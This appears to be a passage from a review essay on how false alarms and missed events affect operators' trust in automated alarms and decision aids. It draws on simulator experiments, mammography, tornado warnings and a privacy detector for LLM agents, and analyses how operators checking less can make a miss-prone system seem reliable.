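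The chemical-plant simulations by Manzey and colleagues, described earlier for their changing base rates, provide some evidence against the idea that misses make a much fainter impression than false alarms. During a practice block of 100 trials, participants heard a buzzer whenever they made a wrong decision. They then estimated how many hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections the alarm system had produced. Their estimates were usually close, with slight deviations only when the PPV was very high or very low. If misses had made a much fainter impression, participants should have underestimated them. However, these participants knew that the block was for learning about the system, and people can count both kinds of error correctly and still resent one more than the other.

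Wiczorek and colleagues also suggest that people are afraid of missing an event. Complying with an alert risks an unnecessary response, but relying on silence risks overlooking a real threat. Reliance may therefore drop sharply at any sign that the system is unreliable, whether a miss or a false alarm, while compliance changes less. This would produce the spillover that Wiczorek and colleagues observed even if false alarms did no special damage to trust.

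In a 2010 study by Gérard and Manzey (*Are false alarms not as bad as supposed after all?*), misses did more damage than false alarms by one measure. As Wiczorek and colleagues summarise it, a few misses caused a disproportionate drop in reliance, while compliance fell only after a larger drop in the PPV.

In a later experiment by Manzey and colleagues, participants could check the system's verdicts, and before starting they saw a table of how many errors of each kind it made. When the NPV was 98%, they checked essentially none of the cases in which the system gave no alarm, but when it was 93% they checked about 40%. Given the system's hit rate and the base rates, this drop in NPV meant about four misses per 100 cases instead of one. When participants also had another task to do, they checked only about 9% of these cases at the lower NPV, so concern about misses had much less effect on checking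 when workload was higher.

The group with an NPV of 98% also counts against the idea that false alarms generally undermine reliance. Only about 10% of the alerts this group saw were correct, and the system gave about 38 false alarms in 100 cases. If false alarms had made participants suspicious of silence, this group should have checked at least some of the cases in which the system gave no alert. Manzey and colleagues found no obvious spillover from false alarms to trust in silence in any of their four experiments. They caution that they had not designed the experiments to detect it, since every change in the base rate moved the PPV and NPV in opposite directions. Their participants had also seen the exact error counts, which may have helped them judge alerts and silences separately.

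Fear of missing an event should depend on what the event is. In *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, Wiczorek and Meyer had 72 students search for the digit 3, and described the task to some as cancer screening and to others as sorting two types of tissue. The points for right and wrong answers were the same in both versions. With a false-alarm-prone system, students in the cancer version often took a second look after both kinds of cue, while those sorting tissue rarely did. False alarms seemed to reduce reliance only when a miss sounded dangerous.

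Wiczorek and Meyer think their study favours fear of missing an event as the explanation, but they say it does not settle the matter. The story made no difference to users of the miss-prone system or of a neutral system whose alerts and silences were equally reliable, although it should have if fear of a miss were the main cause. Users of the neutral system also looked again more often after "no target" cues than after "target" cues in both versions. This suggests that people remain somewhat cautious about silence even without a frightening story, or that looking for a 3 still felt like looking for a threat.

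People may also prefer mistakes made by following an alert to mistakes made by overruling one. *Asymmetries in Human Tolerance of Uncertainty in Interaction with Alarm Systems*, by Günzler and Manzey, reports that people seem to accept a small amount of uncertainty when they comply with an alarm but not when they contradict it. In two of Manzey and colleagues' experiments, participants who could check each alert often acted at once on those that were 90% likely to be true, but rarely dismissed those that were 90% likely to be false, although both mistakes lost them the same number of points. In the other two, where participants could not check alerts or had a further task to do, they ignored most of the alerts that were 90% likely to be false. Either fear of a miss or a general preference for action would explain the reluctance to dismiss alerts in the first two experiments. Neither does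 much to explain Rice and McCarley's result, because a preference for obeying alerts should have made participants more tolerant of the false-alarm-prone aid.

No single explanation fits all the findings. Fear of missing an event explains fragile reliance but doesn't clearly explain why neutral wording should reduce the penalty. Greater attention to alerts explains the effect of wording but not why participants who saw dozens of false alarms left silences unchecked. Both may contribute, to degrees that depend on the display, the workload and the story participants hear. The experiments rule out the simplest version of the visibility argument, in which announcing every error always makes false alarms and misses reduce trust equally. They don't establish how large the remaining difference is, though Bartlett and McCarley's result suggests it can be close to zero.

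### What frequent events and instant feedback leave untested

A user of Dixon and colleagues' miss-prone aid experienced 32 misses in 40 minutes. The aid's silences were wrong 44% of the time, compared with less than 1% for System B. System B would miss an average of 0.7 events in 80 cases, so an operator would have to work through about 3,600 cases to encounter 32 misses. The laboratory results don't show whether such an operator, told of every miss, would become as wary as the students did. A single miss after months of correct silences might alarm the operator because it is so unusual, or might seem like a freak event.

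Low base rates also change how operators experience false alarms. In Wiczorek and colleagues' experiment, even the least reliable alerts were right three times out of four. Many real systems have a PPV far below 50%, and at that level operators may get used to false alarms and stop counting them as failures. Manzey and colleagues tested a base rate of 5%, but they gave feedback after each decision only during practice.

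People may even be too tolerant of false alarms when events are rare. In *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026) asked participants, who knew how likely a bad event was, how much they would pay for warning signals with different error rates. The price they would pay did not fall enough as false alarms became more costly when the event was unlikely, or as misses became more costly when it was likely. Hidden misses cannot explain this, because participants knew the error rates. The result suggests that people could give false alarms too much weight at one base rate and too little at another, such as 50% in a laboratory and 2% in a workplace, although paying for a signal is different from trusting it after months of use.

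Instant feedback also removes the steps, described earlier, at which misses are lost in practice. Even if radiologists gave reported misses and reported false alarms equal weight, their trust would still depend on how many misses were reported to them.

The feedback may also have made participants unusually vigilant. A red flash after every mistake reminds people that an aid's silence can be wrong, and most operators get no such reminder. The 5% of misses that Dixon and colleagues' students accepted is therefore a poor guide to how many an operator would accept without feedback. The students also knew in advance which kind of error their aid would make, whereas an operator often has to work this out from the errors that are discovered.

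Finally, Dixon and colleagues and Wiczorek and colleagues measured what people did, not their stated trust in the system. Slow responses and extra looks at a gauge can reflect distrust, but they can also reflect interruptions, a difficult display or a sensible division of effort between two tasks. A participant who ignores a green cue may think the system is poor, or may trust it well enough but not want to be responsible for missing a threat.

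## Reliability estimates and trust when misses differ in visibility

If operators judge a system by the errors they know about, they should overrate it when its misses are hard to see and rate it lower when its misses are obvious. Researchers can test this by asking people how reliable a system was and comparing their answers with its actual reliability.

### Estimated and actual reliability

Sanchez (2006), in *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance On An Automated Aid*, had 120 people drive a simulated farm vehicle for an hour. Half were aged 18 to 24 and half 65 to 75. They had to stop a square from drifting to the edge of a box and press a key to steer around deer. They could see the field ahead only while holding down the space bar, which kept them from controlling the square. A collision-avoidance system turned red and displayed "AVOID" when it detected a deer.

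The hour consisted of 240 periods of 15 seconds, and the system made 11 errors. For half the participants, ten of these were false alarms, and for the other half, ten were misses.

| | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 50 | 50 |
| Misses | 1 | 10 |
| False alarms | 10 | 1 |
| Correct rejections | 179 | 179 |
| Accuracy | 229 / 240 = 95.4% | 229 / 240 = 95.4% |
| PPV | 50 / 60 = 83.3% | 50 / 51 = 98.0% |
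| NPV | 179 / 180 = 99.4% | 179 / 189 = 94.7% |

Every miss became visible to participants. Those who looked in time saw a deer and no alert, and those who did not react within 15 seconds saw "COLLISION" on the screen and lost an acre. Sanchez also tried to give false alarms and misses the same penalty. Participants read in the instructions that false alarms came from obstacles beside the vehicle's path, so anyone who steered in response to one would hit the obstacle and lose an acre too.

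In Sanchez's study, the kind of error made no significant difference to participants' estimates of the aid's reliability, and most participants thought the aid was less reliable than it was. People who learned of every miss therefore did not overrate the miss-prone aid. Sanchez hid no misses, so the study does not show whether people would have overrated the aid if some misses had stayed hidden.

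Participants trusted the miss-prone aid less than the false-alarm-prone aid, although the two groups gave similar estimates of their aids' reliability. Sanchez had expected false alarms to reduce trust more, because they were more salient and the two errors had equal consequences. Across participants, trust and estimated reliability were only moderately correlated (r = 0.54). Hidden misses could therefore affect trust without affecting reliability estimates, or vice versa.

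The extra distrust may have come from the work that misses created. A participant could expose a false alarm with one look after the alert, and the false-alarm-prone aid gave only 60 alerts. To catch the miss-prone aid's errors, a participant had to keep looking during the 189 times it gave no alert, which took attention away from the square. Participants with this aid did worse at both tasks. The two aids were not equally demanding to use, even though an unnoticed miss and a mistaken response to a false alarm each lost the participant one acre.

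Earlier experiments that Sanchez reviews gave conflicting results. In a 2004 study by Johnson, an aid made nine errors of one kind and three of the other, and older adults gave lower reliability estimates when most of the errors were false alarms. False alarms made more work than misses in that study because participants had to take an extra step to verify an alert. But in 1997, Kantowitz and colleagues tested a traffic information system that was right 77% of the time and found that misses hurt older drivers' trust more. In both Johnson's study and Sanchez's, people rated the aid lower when its errors made more work for them, whether those errors were false alarms or misses.

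Asking for a single reliability percentage is also a blunt way to detect hidden misses. In an earlier experiment by Sanchez, Fisk and Rogers, younger adults gave similar reliability estimates for an aid that was right 80% of the time and one that was right 60% of the time. Hidden misses can change overall accuracy by much less than 20 percentage points. An operator who knows of 19 of System B's 100 errors would put its accuracy at 99.8% instead of 99%, but its hit rate at 92% instead of 55%. A researcher looking for overrated systems would do better to ask how many events the system missed, as Manzey and colleagues did.

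The timing of errors mattered too. Sanchez concentrated the errors in the first half-hour for some participants and in the second for others. Participants who saw the errors in the second half-hour gave the aid lower trust ratings and lower reliability estimates at the end, although the effect on estimates was clear only among older adults. Recent errors may affect judgments more, or participants may have been disappointed when errors began after half an hour without any. Lee and Moray's earlier work on an automatic pump, which Sanchez also describes, supports the second explanation. In that work, a failure after a reliable period reduced trust significantly, while one in the middle of a series of failures had little effect.

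When a system's misses stay hidden, its operator also experiences a long period that seems faultless. The first miss to surface could then badly damage trust, even if it is one of many. But Sanchez's participants learned of each miss within seconds. A radiologist who hears about a cancer the software missed two years ago might treat it as fresh evidence or as an old fault that an update has probably fixed.

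### Missing alarms in simulated cars

A missing alarm is easy to notice when the driver can see the obstacle. In *Real-time Trust Prediction in Conditionally Automated Driving Using Physiological Measures*, Ayoub, Avetisian and colleagues (2022) studied a simulated car that drives itself but asks the driver to take over when it detects a hazard. Students played Tetris on a tablet while the car drove, and rated their trust from 0 to 10 every 25 seconds.

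There were eight events, such as deer or pedestrians ahead. In one group, all eight takeover requests were correct. In the second, four of the eight requests were false alarms, and in the third, the car made no request in four of the eight events. The researchers had told the second and third groups which kind of error their car could make.

Trust averaged 7.97 in the group with no errors, 7.70 with false alarms and 5.60 with misses. The 0.27-point drop with false alarms could have been due to chance, but the 2.37-point drop with misses was too large for chance to be a plausible explanation. Half of the takeover requests in the false-alarm group were false, and drivers could see this by looking at the empty road. Visible false alarms therefore do not always reduce trust much.

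The misses reduced trust much more than the false alarms did, most likely because they were more severe. A missing takeover request leaves the car heading towards a pedestrian, while an unneeded one interrupts a game of Tetris. Visibility would, if anything, have favoured the miss-prone car, because every false alarm came with a spoken command to take over, while a driver absorbed in the game could overlook an obstacle.

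These averages hide large differences between drivers. *Building Trust Profiles in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Avetisyan, Ayoub and colleagues, 2023), which apparently used the same experiment, sorted 70 participants into three groups by their trust, personality and emotions. The kind of error a participant had encountered was the best single predictor of their group, but alone it identified the right group only 60% of the time. The group with the lowest trust regarded unfounded takeover requests as severe malfunctions, while the most confident group was much less bothered by them.

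In *A Case Study of Trust on Autonomous Driving* (Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues, 2019), the alarm signaled only that there was a hazard, not that the driver should take over. Nineteen students each completed 16 three-minute drives in a moving simulator. Each drive contained four hazards, such as a pedestrian crossing or an oncoming truck, and the students adjusted their trust rating, from 1 to 5, with buttons on the steering wheel.

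Trust averaged 3.51 in drives where all four alarms sounded and 3.18 in drives where all four were missing. When all four sounded but there was also one false alarm, trust averaged 3.29 if the false alarm came at the start and 3.44 if it came just before the last hazard. Trust was significantly lower with missing alarms than with faultless alarms or a late false alarm, but not significantly lower than with an early false alarm. The comparisons with false alarms are between four misses and one false alarm.

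The same imbalance affects how often trust appeared to fall. Trust fell within ten seconds of a missing alarm in 67% of the drives that had them, but after only 25% of false alarms. Each drive without alarms had four missing alarms, so there were four chances for a fall. If those chances were equal and independent, a 24% probability of a fall after each missing alarm would produce the 67%, and 24% is about the same as the figure for false alarms. Trust also fell after a correctly announced hazard in 51% of drives, which implies about 16% per hazard on the same assumptions. By this rough calculation, leaving out the alarm raised the probability of a fall from 16% to 24%.

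Misses reduced trust by about 24% of the scale's range in Ayoub and colleagues' experiment, where the system missed half the hazards, but by only about 8% in Sheng and colleagues', where it missed every hazard in the drive. The misses were conspicuous in both experiments, but Ayoub and colleagues' drivers needed the system's request to know when to take control. In half of Sheng and colleagues' drives, a warning was of little use because the driver could not take control. This again suggests that trust depends on the consequences of a miss as well as its visibility, although the experiments differed in too many other ways to establish this.

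Half of Sheng and colleagues' drives were in simulated rain, which limited visibility to 240 metres and could have made unannounced hazards harder to spot. The researchers found no significant effect of weather on trust overall, but they do not report whether missing alarms reduced trust less in the rain.

### Easy misses and dangerous misses

Some misses stand out because the operator finds the case easy. Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, cites a 2006 study by Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson, who found that people distrusted a detection aid and underestimated its reliability when it failed on cases they found easy. Misses and false alarms on these cases reduced trust by similar amounts.

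Müller points out that most studies in which false alarms did more damage than misses used difficult detection tasks, and that the result may not hold when people are fully aware of every target and every mistake. This fits the idea that false alarms seem worse partly because they are more visible. But visibility cannot fully explain Rice and McCarley's baggage experiment, in which participants received feedback after every trial and still used the false-alarm-prone aid less.

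When a target is easy to see, a miss is visible and also makes the machine look incompetent, because people tend to judge what a machine can see by what they can see themselves. A miss in a blurred image might damage trust less, even if someone reported it to the operator. Madhavan and colleagues' result therefore combines the effect of noticing an error with the effect of what the error seems to imply about the machine's competence.

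The misses that operators notice without help will also tend to be the easy ones. Suppose 15 of System B's 90 misses are easy to spot and 75 are hard, and the operator notices 12 of the easy ones and 3 of the hard ones. Easy misses then make up 80% of those the operator knows about, but only 17% of the total. An operator who counted only the 15 known misses would put the hit rate at 110 / 125, or 88%. Another operator might reason that a system that overlooks obvious targets must overlook many difficult ones, and would come closer to the true figure of 55%. Operators who know of few misses could therefore trust the system too much or be suitably suspicious of it, depending on which misses they noticed.

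Müller's own experiments varied how easy a missed person was to see and how much danger the person was in. Participants audited a simulated AI that was supposed to mark everyone near a railway track. In the first experiment, 33 people viewed 48 sequences of ten images and rated the AI's performance from 0 to 100. Each original image appeared beside a copy with red highlights over the people the AI had found. Some of the people it missed were in plain sight, while others were small, partly hidden or in an unusual posture, and their distance from the tracks also varied.

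Müller told participants that the AI's only job was to detect people and that it could not judge risk, so they should have penalised it as much for missing a person on the platform as for missing an equally visible person on the tracks. Across the three experiments, the missed person's position relative to the tracks affected the ratings most, though many other factors also had an effect, including the type of mistake, how plausible it was and how many images it affected. The danger of a miss thus affected the ratings more than the missed person's visibility did.

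However, position and visibility are hard to separate completely. A person lying on the tracks may be more noticeable than one standing at the edge of the picture, and participants may search the tracks first. A generous rating after a hard miss is also ambiguous, because the participant may have forgiven the miss or overlooked it.

These participants were also looking for mistakes, with the original image next to the AI's version. A train operator would have other work to do and would normally see no such comparison. Müller cites a 2025 study by Huegli and colleagues in which an object detector's mistakes made people perform worse without reducing their trust in it. An auditor's low rating therefore does not mean that an operator would trust the system less.

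### Missed privacy reminders

Users may not have noticed a detector's misses in an experiment with language-model agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user with limited instruction. In *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 450 people used an agent that took part in a simulated group discussion on their behalf. The detector checked the agent's messages and displayed a reminder if one seemed to contain sensitive information.

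Researchers later read all 2,250 messages and found 377 that disclosed something the user had asked to keep private. The detector had missed 61 of these and given three unneeded reminders. All the misses affected people whose agents had full access to their private information. Within that group, the 56 people who had at least one disclosure missed by the detector trusted the agent 0.58 points less on a 7-point scale than the 92 whose disclosures it had always caught (p = 0.012).

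Only three people in the experiment saw an unneeded reminder, too few to compare the effects of misses and false alarms. The lower trust also probably did not come from discovering misses. People with a missed reminder were about as likely as those without one to believe that the agent had disclosed something sensitive, and the difference of 3 percentage points could easily have been chance. A missed reminder also means one fewer correct reminder, and seeing the detector work may have increased people's trust in the agent.

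Zhang and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory. They did not assign the misses at random, so the disclosures the detector missed may have differed in other ways, such as being less direct. Trust was also the only one of the six measures that differed significantly. A standard correction for six comparisons would require p to be below about 0.008, so this result would no longer be significant.

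Neither this analysis nor any of the farm, driving and railway experiments varied how often people discovered misses while holding everything else fixed. A direct test would give two groups the same miss-prone aid, with the same misses and losses, and tell one group about every miss and the other about one in ten. This would be difficult because a loss usually reveals the miss that caused it. Researchers could adapt Sanchez's farm task by deducting the lost acres only after participants had rated the aid, and displaying "COLLISION" during the hour to one group but not the other. They would also have to stop the second group from finding more misses by looking at the field more often, for example by fixing when everyone could look.

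### Tornado warnings

The public can notice both false alarms and misses in tornado forecasting. Everyone in the area can receive a false warning, and a tornado that strikes a town without warning leaves obvious damage. American forecasters warn of about seven in ten confirmed tornadoes, and about three in four warnings are false alarms. If each correct warning corresponded to one tornado, there would be about 210 false alarms and 30 misses for every 100 tornadoes.

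In *False Alarms and Missed Events*, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) write that theory and conventional wisdom suggest errors make warnings less credible and people less likely to take protective action next time. They describe the research on how accuracy affects the public's response as incomplete and inconclusive. In a conference paper with the same title, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2013) asked whether people correctly remember how many warnings forecasters had recently issued for their area.

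In four other surveys, of 4,162 people in total, residents of the southeastern United States thought tornado warnings were more accurate than they were. The researchers concluded that fears of false alarms making the public complacent might be overblown. So people can overrate a system even when its most frequent errors are false alarms that anyone could observe.

One reason may be that people disagree about what counts as a false alarm. If a tornado touches down inside the warned area but ten miles from a resident who took shelter, the forecaster can count a hit, while the resident may remember a false alarm. Another resident may think a warning was justified because a storm came close, even though no tornado formed. So even when an error is publicised, people may not recognise it as an error.

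Actual errors may nonetheless affect behaviour. Another survey found that a county's actual false-alarm ratio, the share of its warnings that were false, did not predict residents' estimates of that ratio but did predict how they responded to warnings. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* reports that when the local false-alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths from a tornado were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher, other things being equal. This is consistent with false alarms making people slower to take shelter, although casualty records do not measure trust.

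If both results are right, people can respond to a system's errors without being able to say how common the errors are. Similarly, Sanchez's participants trusted the miss-prone aid less but did not rate it as less reliable. People's estimates of a system's accuracy could therefore show no effect of false alarms even when false alarms had changed their behavior.

The tornado evidence is much less informative about misses, and in real events a miss's visibility is hard to separate from its severity. An unannounced tornado that destroys a town becomes national news because of the destruction, while one that crosses empty fields may be known only to the forecasters who missed it.

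## Why confidence in a miss-prone system can sustain itself

An operator can find some of a system's misses by checking cases in which it gave no alert. If the checks reveal no misses, the operator has a reason to rely on the system more and check it less. Fewer checks reveal fewer misses, so the system can seem to improve simply because the operator is checking less often.

System B missed 90 events in 9,880 silences. Suppose the operator checks some of the silences at random and recognises every miss among them.

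| Share of silences checked | Number checked | Misses found on average | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 494 | 4.5 | 99% |
| 1% | 99 | 0.9 | 60% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 0.09 | 9% |

If the operator checks a share f of the silences, each miss goes unnoticed with probability 1 − f, so the chance of finding at least one of the 90 is 1 − (1 − f)⁹⁰. Ten checks that find no miss are almost no evidence that B is reliable, because ten checks of B would find none 91% of the time. But an operator who doesn't track which silences they checked may remember only that B was silent thousands of times and never seemed to be wrong.

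An operator who checks fewer silences whenever the checks find nothing may never find a miss. Suppose B is silent 988 times a month, nine of them wrongly, and the operator starts by checking 5% of the silences, or about 49. There is a 63% chance that the first month's checks find no misses. If the operator halves the rate after every such month, they have a 40% chance of never finding a miss, however long B runs, because they will make fewer than 100 checks in total. At a steady 5%, the chance of having found nothing would fall to 1% within ten months. The operator would also find a miss eventually if they reduced the rate more slowly, checking a half, a third and a quarter of the original number in the following months, and so on, because the total number of checks would grow without limit.

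Finding a few misses helps only if the operator interprets them correctly. Checking 5% of the silences finds 4.5 misses on average. Dividing by the 494 silences checked gives the correct miss rate of 0.91%, but an operator who counts every unchecked silence as correct divides by all 9,880 and gets 0.05%. In the earlier inspection example, an operator who used the lower figure would value an inspection at less than a quarter of its cost and stop inspecting.

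### Do quiet periods reduce checking?

Researchers use "complacency" to mean too little monitoring or cross-checking of an automated system. It can lead to an omission error, in which the operator fails to respond to an event because the system gave no alert. In a commission error, the operator follows the system's advice when it is wrong.

*Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) reviews the experiments that made these terms common. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found both errors among pilots in a simulated flight, and later among students doing similar monitoring tasks. They told the students that the automated aid could fail but that their other instruments were completely reliable. Students whose aid sometimes failed still made more errors than students without an aid, even though the other instruments would have exposed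 the failures.

The researchers attributed the errors to complacency or reduced vigilance. Moray objects that calling this complacency blames operators for what may be a fault in the tool. Wickens and Dixon argue that operators often know an aid is unreliable but depend on it anyway because they need their attention for other tasks. If so, operators can check less without first becoming overconfident.

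These experiments compared people with and without an aid. The loop also requires operators to check less as good experience builds up. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, propose that each correct piece of advice raises trust, and the operator puts less effort into checking. If nothing bad follows, which is likely with a reliable aid, the operator learns that the effort was unnecessary and reduces it further. The researchers also expected an opposing process, in which each failure lowers trust by much more than a success raises it.

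In a test of this idea, 88 engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When a fault occurred, an aid raised the alarm, gave a diagnosis and offered to carry out the repair. Students could check the diagnosis by opening readings on the screen. Some saw five correct diagnoses in a row before a wrong one, and others saw 20. Half of the students had also seen a wrong diagnosis at the beginning.

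Among students with no early failure, trust rose over the first three half-hour blocks, as the theory predicts. But their checking didn't fall significantly, and they opened an average of 92% of the readings they needed. A longer run of correct diagnoses also didn't make them more likely to accept the wrong one. Six of 22 students accepted it after five correct diagnoses, and three of 22 after 20. The difference is the opposite of what the theory predicts, but it could easily be chance.

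In an earlier experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students did check less over time, but they mostly dropped useful, nonessential readings and still opened over 90% of the essential ones. However, they skipped more of the necessary steps when a fault took a complicated procedure to verify, especially if their aid also carried out the repairs. This suggests that operators give up laborious checks first. If misses tend to occur in difficult cases, operators would be skipping the checks that could have found them.

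An aid's reliability seems to matter more than how long someone has used it. Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2014), in *Operators’ Adaptation to Imperfect Automation*, describe a 2007 experiment by Bailey and Scerbo in which people flew a simulated aircraft while an aid checked several displays for failures. The aid was right 87%, 98% or 99.7% of the time. The more reliable it was, the less people monitored the displays and the fewer of its misses they caught. Neither effect changed over three sessions of about 100 minutes each.

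People check a reliable aid less, but the evidence that they keep reducing their checks during a quiet period is weak. The laboratory experiments lasted only a few hours, which may be too short to show it. An operator who checks slightly less each month could be checking almost nothing after two years, and an experiment that short would not detect the change.

### Looking at a miss without recognising it

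The calculations for System B assumed that an operator recognises every miss among the cases they check. Mammography shows why this is too optimistic. A radiologist normally looks at the whole image, including the parts the software left unmarked, and at Johns Hopkins this exposed half of the software's known misses. But a radiologist who knows that the software marked nothing may search less carefully, or may see a suspicious spot and decide it is harmless.

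Alberdi and colleagues studied an older kind of software that marked suspicious areas for radiologists to consider. Previous studies had concluded that it either helped or made no difference on average. Alberdi's team found that it reduced errors by some radiologists on some cases and increased errors by others. Too much trust in the software did not fully explain the harm, which could occur even when radiologists said they distrusted it.

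A radiologist might miss an unmarked cancer that they would have found without the software, for several possible reasons. Most unmarked areas are healthy, so it is reasonable to search them less, particularly if checking the marks takes a lot of time. Radiologists must also limit how many healthy women they recall. If the software leads them to recall more women with marked spots, they may compensate by requiring stronger evidence before recalling a woman without any. A radiologist might also reverse a decision to recall a woman after seeing no mark, although the instructions forbade this. Finally, when a case was very uncertain, radiologists sometimes relied on software they did not trust because they had nothing better.

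Operators are right to require stronger evidence when a system is silent, as Douer and Meyer's formula showed earlier, but how much stronger depends on the system's true miss rate. Suppose an operator of System B has their own evidence, independent of B's, with a sensitivity of 3, and both kinds of error are equally bad. Without B, the operator would recognise about 58% of real events. If B was silent and the operator knew that it had missed 90 events, they would recognise about 47% of the misses they checked. If they thought B had missed only nine, they would require ten times as much evidence and recognise about 20%. An operator who underestimates B's misses would therefore find fewer of them, even if they checked just as often.

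People can also look at the evidence and not take it in. In Manzey and colleagues' second experiment, eleven students accepted the aid's wrong diagnosis. Five of them had opened every reading needed to see that it was wrong, but four of the five could not correctly report what the readings showed. Three remembered a nitrogen flow that was far too low as normal, as it would have been if the aid had been right. A log would have recorded all of these checks as complete.

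### Unnoticed loss of reliability

A system can also get worse after the operator has learned to rely on it. If a camera lens gets dirty or intruders change their methods, the system can start missing more events without any sign to the operator.

In *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an experiment on how people notice a decline in an automated aid's reliability. Sixty participants inspected smartphone screens for scratches with the help of an aid that was right 75% or 90% of the time during training. Over the next 100 trials, its accuracy stayed the same or was 5 or 10 percentage points lower. Participants checked each of the aid's outputs and pressed a button when they first thought it had become less reliable.

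According to the researchers' fitted equations, a typical participant whose aid had dropped from 90% to 80% accuracy had about an even chance of having reported the drop after 40 trials. For a drop to 85%, this took between 80 and 100 trials. The smaller drop added only five errors per 100 trials to the ten that participants had learned to expect, so it makes sense that they needed most of the session to be sure.

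A good early record made people slower to report small declines. The aid that started at 90% had to lose 4.6 points for people to have an even chance of reporting the decline within 100 trials, while the aid that started at 75% had to lose only 2.5. Tan and colleagues suggest that people with a reliable aid put its early errors down to chance.

However, this caution also prevented mistaken reports. The same equations give a 31% chance that a typical user of the 75% aid would report a decline when there was none, compared with 9% for the 90% aid. After a real drop of five points, the chance of a report was 68% with the 75% aid and 55% with the 90% aid. Users of the better aid were therefore at least as good at telling a real decline from no decline, but they needed more evidence before reporting one.

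The analysis combines false alarms and misses, so it does not show which increase people notice sooner. Even participants who checked every output took a long time to notice small declines, and most operators check far less. If System B's misses doubled from 90 to 180, an operator who checked 1% of its silences would find 1.8 on average instead of 0.9, and would still have a 16% chance of finding none.

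### Operators who compensate for misses

There is also good evidence that people notice when an alarm misses a lot and watch the process themselves. Onnasch and colleagues tested this with 65 students, who had to keep a moving cursor on a target, manage fuel tanks and watch four engine gauges at the same time. One group had no alarm. The other four had a gauge alarm that gave no false alarms but caught only 68.75%, 75%, 87.5% or 93.75% of malfunctions. There were 16 malfunctions in each of three ten-minute blocks, so the worst alarm missed 15 in total and the best missed three.

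The researchers told participants that the alarm was imperfect, but not how imperfect. If neither the alarm nor the participant noticed a malfunction within ten seconds, the gauge reset itself and nothing else happened. Participants therefore learned of a miss only when they caught the malfunction themselves, as in the loop.

Eye-tracking showed that participants with the worst alarm looked at the gauges more and more while the alarm was silent. By the end, they watched the gauges about as much as the group with no alarm. In the other three alarm groups, the time spent on the gauges hardly changed. Together with their alarm, participants in the worst-alarm group caught 91% of malfunctions, compared with 73% for participants working without an alarm. But watching the gauges took attention away from the tracking task, and their tracking got worse over the three blocks while everyone else's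 improved.

These participants escaped the loop because they found plenty of misses. *Operators’ Adaption to Unreliability of Alarm Systems*, an earlier report on the same experiment, reports that participants caught 75% of the misses with the worst alarm (about 11 out of 15) and 51% with the best (about 1.5 out of three). The difference was not statistically significant, but it is in the direction the loop predicts, since people found a smaller share of the misses when there were fewer of them.

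Participants also did not overrate the alarms. On average, users of the worst alarm rated its reliability at 67%, very close to the true figure, and users of the best alarm rated theirs at 87%, which was too low. If they had counted only the errors they knew about, the worst alarm would have seemed to catch about 75% of malfunctions and the best about 97%. Participants had been told in advance that the alarm was imperfect, which may have led them to allow for misses they had not seen. This is evidence against the assumption that people always treat an unknown outcome as a success.

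An operator's chance of discovering misses depends on how often they occur during checking. The worst alarm in this experiment missed a malfunction every two minutes on average. Although System B's hit rate is even lower, at 55%, its events are rare, so an operator has to check about 110 silences to find one miss. An operator who checks 5% of silences will go through about 2,200 of them to do so.

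Compensating for misses is also tiring. Onnasch and colleagues note that their participants worked for only half an hour and might not have been able to monitor so closely for longer. An operator who watches the gauges carefully at the start of a shift but stops towards the end would find fewer misses, even without becoming more confident in the alarm.

### Checks prompted by false alarms

False alarms can also keep an operator checking. In the digit-search experiment described earlier, Wiczorek and Meyer let students take a second look at an image before answering. Students lost 2 points for a second look, gained 10 for a correct answer and lost 10 for a wrong one, so looking again was worthwhile if it raised the chance of being right by more than 10 percentage points.

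With the miss-prone system, 60% of "no target" cues and 80% of "target" cues were correct. Its users took a second look more often after "no target" cues in both the cancer and the tissue versions of the task, as one would expect of people who know which of a system's outputs to doubt. Their re-checking did not decline over two blocks of 80 trials, so there was no sign of a loop starting.

The false-alarm-prone system had these figures almost reversed, with 60% of "target" cues and 80% of "no target" cues correct. In the cancer version, its users took second looks after "no target" cues, which gave them a chance to find the system's misses, even though most of its errors were false alarms. If operators behave this way at work, false alarms have the unplanned effect of making them check for misses when the system is silent.

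Suppose each false alarm makes System B's operator uneasy enough to check ten silences. B's ten false alarms would lead to 100 checks and expose about one miss. If B instead gave 90 false alarms and still had 90 misses, the operator would make 900 checks and find about eight misses. The operator would then have a much better idea of how much B misses, but could have learned the same from 900 checks without the extra false alarms.

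The evidence for this effect is limited. When the three systems were combined, students took a second look more often after "no target" cues, which was unlikely to be chance, but how they treated the two cues did not differ significantly between systems. Also, at least one in five of the silences was wrong. Under the same scoring, a second look after one of System B's silences could gain less than 0.2 points on average, far less than the points lost by looking, so people would have little reason to take one unless a miss was much more harmful.

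Other studies found no such benefit. In the chemical-plant simulations described earlier, frequent false alarms did not lead participants to check silences when the NPV was high. In a 2006 experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper, seeing an aid give wrong diagnoses made people check its later diagnoses more thoroughly, but not check more while it reported no fault. The aid had misdiagnosed real faults, so a false alarm might have had a different effect.

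False alarms can even lead operators to check less of what the system did not flag. Radiologists often want to work out why the software marked each spot, and Alberdi and colleagues point out that this takes time they could have spent searching the rest of the image. Whether false alarms expose misses or help hide them probably depends on how busy the operator is. A guard with nothing else to do may walk around the building after a false alarm, while one with six more alerts waiting will clear it and open the next.

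### What breaks the loop

The loop can run only if misses rarely come to light without a check. A driver whose car fails to warn of an obstacle, for example, can find out without checking the system. Early checks must also find few or no misses, which is likely when events are rare, and the operator must respond by checking less. The loop is strongest when checking takes time away from other work. Requiring operators to check at a fixed rate prevents it, because the number of checks no longer depends on how much they trust the system.

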